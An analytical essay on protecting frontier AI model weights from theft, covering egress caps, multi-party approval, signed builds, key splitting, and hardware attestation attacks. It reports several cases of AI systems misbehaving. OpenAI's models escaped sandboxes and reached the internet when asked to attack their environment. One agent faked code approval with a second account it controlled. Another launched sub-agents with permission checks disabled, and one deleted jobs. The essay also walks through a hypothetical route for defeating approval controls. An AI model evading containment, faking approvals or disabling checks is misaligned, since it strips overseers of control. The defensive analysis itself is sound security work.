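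The limit also determines how fast defenders have to react. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm system for its models' behaviour that aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that hour, an intruder could copy Kimi K3 out almost three times over a connection of ten gigabits per second. To lose no more than 1% of the file in an hour, a company would need a limit of about 35 megabits per second. OpenAI built this system to watch models, but an alarm for intruders with the same reaction time would need the same limit.

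### What the experts recommend

For its highest security level, RAND's 2024 report recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, and new hardware that would let people query a model but not extract it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led that work, later called for a national effort to reach that level.

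The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard, is a non-profit group founded in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk that May, its co-lead Thiergart (2025) put its size at around 40 people. By March 2026 its technical track had 100 people, including engineers from the leading AI companies. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, but the draft states that this is not an endorsement. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft is a plan rather than a description of what any company does now, and it concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

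The cap on outgoing data is the central protection against theft in this plan. Hardware enforces it, so it should hold even if nobody notices the intruder. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet proposed numbers for the cap. They acknowledge that each weight enclave would have to fit in one building and could not connect directly to other enclaves, so companies that spread a training run over several data centres would have to change their methods or stop. One idea in the draft, which they call speculative, is to carry the day's updates between sites on drives.

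ESET and the task force disagree, at least in emphasis, about what to do first. The draft requires shielding against radio emissions, while ESET argues that defenders should deal with USB drives before channels that no publicly known attacker has used. I think ESET is right for a company mainly worried about a repeat of the Bybit theft. That theft needed no such channel, and the most important measures against it would be fairly ordinary: no connected laptop that can reach the weights, no unapproved drives, and an egress limit that a stolen session cannot change. Shielding makes sense against the attackers the draft is meant to stop, who may be years ahead of anything in the public record and whose methods ESET could not have counted.

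Isolating the weights also leaves a company's research methods exposed, and RAND considers these far harder to contain than the weights. The SL5 network would hold much of the code and many of the documents, but researchers would still know the methods and could disclose them outside work.

### Containing a model and keeping out thieves

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. The arrangement resembles the isolated network that the task force recommends, but after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI mainly wanted to prevent its models from getting out and attacking other people's systems. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

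OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) described an "offline world" for training and testing. The company had its strongest models attack it, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, confirms that frontier training has no live internet access and that models keep testing the boundaries. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

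These measures protect less against theft than one might expect. A company contains a model by isolating the environment where the model's commands run, but the weights can be outside it, on servers that run the model and send its commands in. A thief with an administrator's session on those servers could copy the weights without entering that environment. The 35-second stop would not prevent the copying either, because it halts the model's output, and copying a file doesn't require the model to run.

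Conversely, a company could protect its weights well against theft but contain the model poorly. For example, it could lock the weights in an enclave with a strict egress limit and still let the model browse the web and operate other people's computers through its outputs.

The two aims both apply when a model tries to copy its own weights to the outside. An egress limit works equally well whether a person or a model makes the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that turns against its developer as a kind of insider. They expect most defences against hostile states to help against such a model, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for that case.

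Some of OpenAI's changes should also make a theft like Bybit's harder. Since the summer it has reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account keeps even when it doesn't need them. It has also arranged its networks so that taking over one job or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. At Safe, one stolen session eventually let the attackers change what Bybit's executives saw.

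When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, because the files are so large that a limit could slow their theft. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and did not publish the limit. Without that number and the size of the smallest usable copy, outsiders can't calculate whether a theft would take hours or months.

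## What the theft implies for multi-party approval of access to model weights

An egress limit protects model weights only if nobody can raise it alone, so the usual safeguard is multi-party authorization. The British bank Monzo (2023) describes a typical version, in which automated processes make most changes after other engineers have reviewed them. When somebody has to make a change by hand, two engineers raise their privileges together for a limited time. AI companies have adopted similar rules for access to weights. Bybit also required several people to approve a transfer, and the way that rule failed shows what a rule for weights has to cover.

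### Five actions to protect

A company can require a second person's approval for at least five kinds of action.

| Action | What one person could do without a second approval |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the weights | Copy the file to another machine inside the company |
| Exporting them | Send the file out, or carry it out on a drive |
| Running new code beside them | Make a program that can already read the weights copy them |
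| Changing network limits | Cut the time for sending the file from weeks to hours |
| Changing the approval system | Remove the rule, or create a second account and approve his own requests |

Requiring multi-party approval only for reading and exporting the weights leaves them exposed if any engineer can deploy code to the servers that run the model. Those servers can already read the weights, so an intruder with one engineer's session can deploy a program that copies them without anyone receiving a request for access.

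Let n(a) be the number of people who must agree to action a. A theft takes some route R, which is a series of actions. The thief has to deceive, impersonate or recruit at least as many people as the most closely guarded action on that route requires. He will choose the easiest route, so the company's real threshold can be as low as

min over routes R of ( max over actions a in R of n(a) )

Suppose reading the weights and exporting them each require two people, and every other action requires one. Two people could read the weights and then export them, but one person could instead deploy a program and raise the network limit so that the program can send the file itself. The real threshold is therefore one person, and would remain so even if reading required five.

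The approval system matters most. If one administrator can rewrite its rules, he can first set every n(a) to one. A less visible risk is shared administrator credentials or recovery secrets, which Syed and colleagues, writing about exchanges, warn can turn services that look separate into a single point of failure.

Approvals also have to come from different people, but software can check only that they come from different accounts. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise with internet access switched on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's document, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It hid the code in a genuine bug fix and used a second account it controlled to fake approval of the change. Faking approval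 this way is harder in a company's internal system, which has a fixed list of staff, but an intruder who can add accounts to that list could still do it.

### When nobody has to be asked

In many approval systems, the approval is only a software setting. A program records who requested and approved access, then grants the permission through the cloud service. The cloud service stores the permission but not the approval, so anyone with a sufficiently powerful administrator session can grant the same permission directly. Like the change to Safe's storage, this bypasses the approval process, so adding approvers does not prevent it.

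Software can also bypass a check by accident. ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Monitoring did not cover these agents, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this. The incident did not involve weights, but it illustrates a check that a program could skip.

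The alternative is to enforce approval with encryption keys. If decrypting the weights requires two people's keys, an attacker with only an administrator's session can't decrypt them. The attacker then has to deceive the approvers, as at Bybit, which is much harder than bypassing the approval step.

### A routine update that copies the weights

In a hypothetical case, an intruder controls the laptop of an engineer who works on serving software, the programs that load a model and answer customers. The intruder submits an update meant to make servers start faster by keeping a second copy of the weights nearby. The update does this, but he also wants the program to send that copy, piece by piece, to another internal server he controls.

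With a weak design, the theft could go like this:

1. The intruder files the request from the engineer's account without the part that sends the copy.
2. Two colleagues open the approval page on their work laptops. They see a sensible description, harmless code and a row of passed tests, and they approve.
3. The approval belongs to the request's number. The intruder now adds the missing part, and the release process builds whatever the request contains at that moment.
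4. The servers start the new program. They already have permission to read the weights, so there is nothing more to approve.
5. The program sends the weights to the intruder's server. He uses a stolen administrator session to raise the egress limit overnight, and sends the file out.

Both approvals were genuine, but neither colleague saw the code that ran. A related weakness, a movable version label, was behind OpenAI's Axios incident.

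A strong design would treat the same request differently:

1. The request names one exact version of the source code. Two unrelated machines build it and compare the results. The finished file's hash serves as its fingerprint.
2. A checking program that the engineer cannot edit lists what the update would do. It reads the weights, as the old version did, but it also contacts a server that the old version never contacted.
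3. Two approvers, neither of them the engineer, read the list on separate devices. Each device signs the fingerprint.
4. When a server starts the program, its hardware produces an attestation. A key service releases the decryption key for the weights only if the attested fingerprint has both signatures.
5. The network blocks the new connection unless different people have approved it.

The intruder can no longer add code after the approval, because the fingerprint would change and the server would not get the key. He has to show the copying code to the approvers and hope they miss it. Even if they miss it, he still needs the change to the network.

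Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes parts of such a design. A Claude model reviews proposed code changes and looks for, among other things, mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. Where appropriate, automatic tests also confirm that security rules still hold, for example that two machines barred from exchanging traffic still can't. The AI reviewer would be a useful second reader of the intruder's update. But if the same model reviews every change, a trick that fools it once will probably work again, so its reviews are not independent checks.

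Another Anthropic project might catch a thief at a later stage. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, says the company has a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. It also says the company signs all its internal traffic in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The purpose is to detect tampering, but such a check might also detect a program that hid pieces of the weights among the answers, because the program would be sending text that the model had not produced.

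### Approving on a separate device

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Google engineers, points out that the approvers in ordinary multi-party authorization usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one can probably take over several. The book suggests having people confirm sensitive requests on a hardened mobile device instead of giving everybody a second, locked-down computer, which it considers expensive and hard to sustain.

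Confirming each request on a separate device stops a thief who controls only an employee's laptop, but not a dishonest employee, who can confirm his own request. A company therefore needs both the separate device and a second person's approval.

A separate device also doesn't help much if it displays whatever a central server sends it. Syed and colleagues point out that signers who all trust one compromised approval service can all endorse the same malicious request. That service would be the equivalent of Safe's signing page. The device therefore needs something like clear signing, which is easier to provide for a short list of permissions than for a program.

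Distrust's *Threat model* recommends that each administrator hold a separate hardware key and suggests smart cards that work only when touched. Such a card prevents malware from signing in the background, but the touch shows only that someone was present. The Bybit theft succeeded even though executives had to press a button to sign. Distrust also recommends that a separate expert sign important code after a security review, which adds a person whose job is to understand the code.

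### Approving a fingerprint

Tying the approval to a fingerprint solves the problem of code changing after people have approved it, but the fingerprint has to cover everything that determines what the program does. If the program reads its backup server's address from a settings file that the fingerprint doesn't cover, an intruder can change the address without invalidating either signature. The same is true of any component the program downloads after it starts.

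Old approvals are another weak point. If two people approved a version last year that turned out to have a security flaw, their signatures are still genuine, so an intruder could start that version and exploit the flaw. The key service therefore needs a list of withdrawn versions that nobody can roll back without being detected. Syed and colleagues similarly require that restoring an old copy of an exchange's disk not bring back an old signing policy.

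### Splitting the decryption key

With secret sharing, several people can hold a key without any of them having it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To split a secret number s between two people, pick a random number a and calculate

f(x) = s + ax

The first person gets f(1) = s + a and the second gets f(2) = s + 2a. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Together, the two people can recover the secret by computing 2f(1) − f(2) = s. Either share alone reveals nothing about s, because a could be any number, so every value of s is equally likely. Adding higher powers of x to f lets, for example, any three of five people recover the key, so the company can lose two shares without losing its weights.

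Splitting the decryption key into shares held by different people would defeat an intruder who has administrator rights but no shares. However, whoever controls the machine where the holders combine their shares can keep the key and later decrypt any copy of the weights encrypted with it, without further approval. The holders should therefore combine their shares only inside protected hardware, or use a method in which each contributes to the decryption and the whole key never exists in one place. Changing the key regularly also limits the damage, but a thief who has already copied the encrypted file can still open that copy with the old key.

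Splitting the decryption key also works better for stored copies of the weights than for copies in use. Servers restart too often for the key holders to supply their shares each time, so the holders would have to authorise a key service to act for them under fixed rules. Attackers would then target that service. Splitting the key also doesn't protect the weights on a running server, where they are already decrypted.

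All of these designs are secure only if nobody can break their signatures or encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer American post-quantum standards. If an approval system's signature method is among the weak ones, a thief might forge approvals without deceiving anyone, so these systems should be among the first to move to the new standards.

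### Attestation and attacks on the hardware

Attestation lets a key service verify which program a server is running, but not whether that program should be running. Syed and colleagues make this point about payments, where evidence that a machine is sound doesn't show that a customer requested the payment. They add that an attacker may still take over a program after the check. A thief who exploited a flaw in approved serving software would control a program that already had the right fingerprint, both signatures and the key.

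The hardware is weaker than its makers' descriptions may suggest. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a small device between a server's memory and its main board and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The encryption always produces the same output for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret attestation keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000 and worked against current server protections from Intel and AMD. The researchers could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips. Another attack published that autumn, Battering RAM, used a $50 device on an older type of memory. Intel and AMD don't consider attacks by someone with physical access to be within the scope of these protections.

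A thief could use this physical attack without going near the victim's servers, just as the thieves who robbed Bybit never went near Safe's. He could buy a server of the right type, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to forge evidence that his machine is running approved software. A key service that accepts any genuine chip would then send him, over the internet, the key it holds.

A fairly simple remedy is for the company to keep a register of the chips in its own data centres and release keys only to those chips, over its own network. The thief would then have to tamper with one of the registered machines. No single administrator should be able to change the register either.

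### Objections and replies

Code is harder to read than a payment, which limits what any approval of code can achieve. Bybit's executives needed to check a recipient and an amount. A software update may change hundreds of lines, and a skilled attacker can make a deliberate flaw look like an ordinary mistake. Even an expert who reads every line may not see what the program will do, so a clearer screen would not solve this problem.

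The best response is to reduce the amount of code that needs multi-party approval. A small program could decrypt and load the weights, while the rest of the serving software sends it requests and receives outputs without access to the weights file. Updates to the rest would need only ordinary review. For the small program, approvers could review a list of permissions as well as the code. This still requires some trust in reviewers, because the software that does the model's calculations has to read the weights, and developers often change it to make it faster.

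**People come to approve frequent requests out of habit.** A company that deploys 20 updates each working day deploys about 5,000 a year. If two people each spend ten minutes reviewing every update, the reviews take about 1,670 hours a year, close to one full-time job. Almost every update is harmless, so the reviewers learn to click "approve". Bybit's executives had far fewer requests to approve and still treated approval as routine.

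Again, fewer requests would help. If only 2% of the updates touch the small program that handles the weights, having two people spend an hour on each of those 100 updates would take 200 hours a year. Software can review some of the rest. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. A company could also slip in harmless test requests that ought to be refused and count how many get through, to measure how often its approvers miss something, which nobody had measured for Bybit.

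**Emergency access can bypass multi-party approval.** When a service fails at night, engineers can't always wait for the normal process, so most companies have a way around it. An attacker can look for this emergency route, or cause an outage so that somebody opens it. Monzo requires two engineers even in an emergency, which suggests that access can be fast and still require a second person. The Google book recommends restricting emergency access to a few people and specific locations, monitoring every use closely, and testing the mechanism regularly.

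The scope of emergency access matters even more. To repair a service, an engineer may need to stop a program, restart it or go back to an earlier approved version. None of this requires exporting the weights or running unreviewed code beside them. A company could let one person make these repairs at any hour and still require two people to export the weights or run unreviewed code. Syed and colleagues apply the same principle to exchanges, where a button for pausing withdrawals must not also be able to move money.

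Some unusual failures would still require new code to fix. In those cases, a delay of an hour or so while a second person reads the code seems reasonable for a company whose most valuable asset fits on one portable drive.

### What the companies have published

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* recommended two-party control for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Its policy page still lists its October 2024 plans (Anthropic, 2026). They include multi-party authorization and mandatory review of production code, with the aim of removing permanent high-level access to weights.

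By May 2025 the rule was in force. An employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These controls belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's name for a set of stricter safeguards. Anthropic has published more about how they apply to some of the five actions than to others.

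| Action | What Anthropic has published |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the weights | Security key, stated reason, second person's approval, automatic expiry |
| Exporting them | Limits on outgoing data, and a block on writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter |
| Running new code beside them | Human review of most important infrastructure code, with additional reviews for some changes |
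| Changing network limits | Security review of infrastructure changes, but no stated number of approvers |
| Changing the approval system | Signed code changes and designated owners for critical parts, but no statement on whether one administrator can override it |

Some other controls directly target stolen sessions. Privileged users of Anthropic's cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, compared with every 12 hours at Safe. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, to make stolen tokens useless on an attacker's own machines. The same restriction at Safe would have forced the Bybit thieves to work through the developer's laptop.

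Anthropic does not claim that these measures would stop a group like TraderTraitor. ASL-3 excludes from its scope state hackers who specifically target the company. It also excludes what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The two-party rule governs these same people's requests. A thief who controls such a person's laptop can do much of what that person can, but can't physically touch the security key.

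ai.rud.is reports that, by Anthropic's account, no leading AI developer can yet withstand sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 once AI can automate the work of large research teams. At that point, companies would also need controls that stop even their chief executives and most privileged engineers from getting around the rules on internal use of models. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations if its competitors don't.

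OpenAI's June 2024 post *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes a similar rule, under which access to storage that holds research weights needs approval from more than one person and expires. OpenAI has changed its training environment a good deal since then.

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, included a security level that would have prevented people outside the core research team from accessing weights on their own, with exceptions for business needs. The September 2025 version instead recommends a security level on RAND's scale for each dangerous capability, so outsiders have less idea of who has to approve what.

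RAND's 2024 report recommends keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and using hardware that protects the weights while a model is running. These measures make a two-person rule easier to enforce because they leave fewer copies and fewer people to cover.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone could read the rules of Bybit's wallet on the blockchain, including the rule that three signatures were enough to replace the wallet's program. Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's approval rules this way, so they have to rely mostly on the company's own description.

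Those descriptions leave out the exceptions. In May 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as one of its next steps, so some existed. Its April 2026 report has a footnote to the two-party rule, but Anthropic redacted the text to protect intellectual property. In the August report, according to ai.rud.is, caveats on six of the ten listed controls are redacted, and readers can't tell which six. There are good reasons not to publish a list of gaps, since thieves could read it too, but outsiders can't tell whether the two-party rule can be bypassed, which is the central question about such a rule.

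Anthropic holds several security certifications, and outside audits of its early ASL-3 design led to improvements. However, a certificate is fairly weak evidence that a stolen administrator session could not bypass multi-party approval, because it may confirm only that the company has an approval process.

Independent reviewers have had deeper access on other subjects. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Neither exercise covered approval of access to weights, but both suggest that a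 company can open sensitive systems to outsiders without publishing the details.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably falls short of its own security standard, because the standard covers corporate espionage teams and the cloud companies that host Claude have physical access to machines holding the weights. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval of access. Those controls would do little if a partner's management ordered the theft, and attacks like TEE.fail strengthen the argument by giving companies less reason to trust the hardware. How likely a cloud company is to risk its business this way is a separate question.

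A more useful test would start where the Bybit thieves did. An AI company could give an outside team one engineer's live session, and later one administrator's, and see whether the team can reach the weights without a second person's approval. The company could publish the test's result and date, and the number of people required for each of the five actions, without revealing how the controls work.
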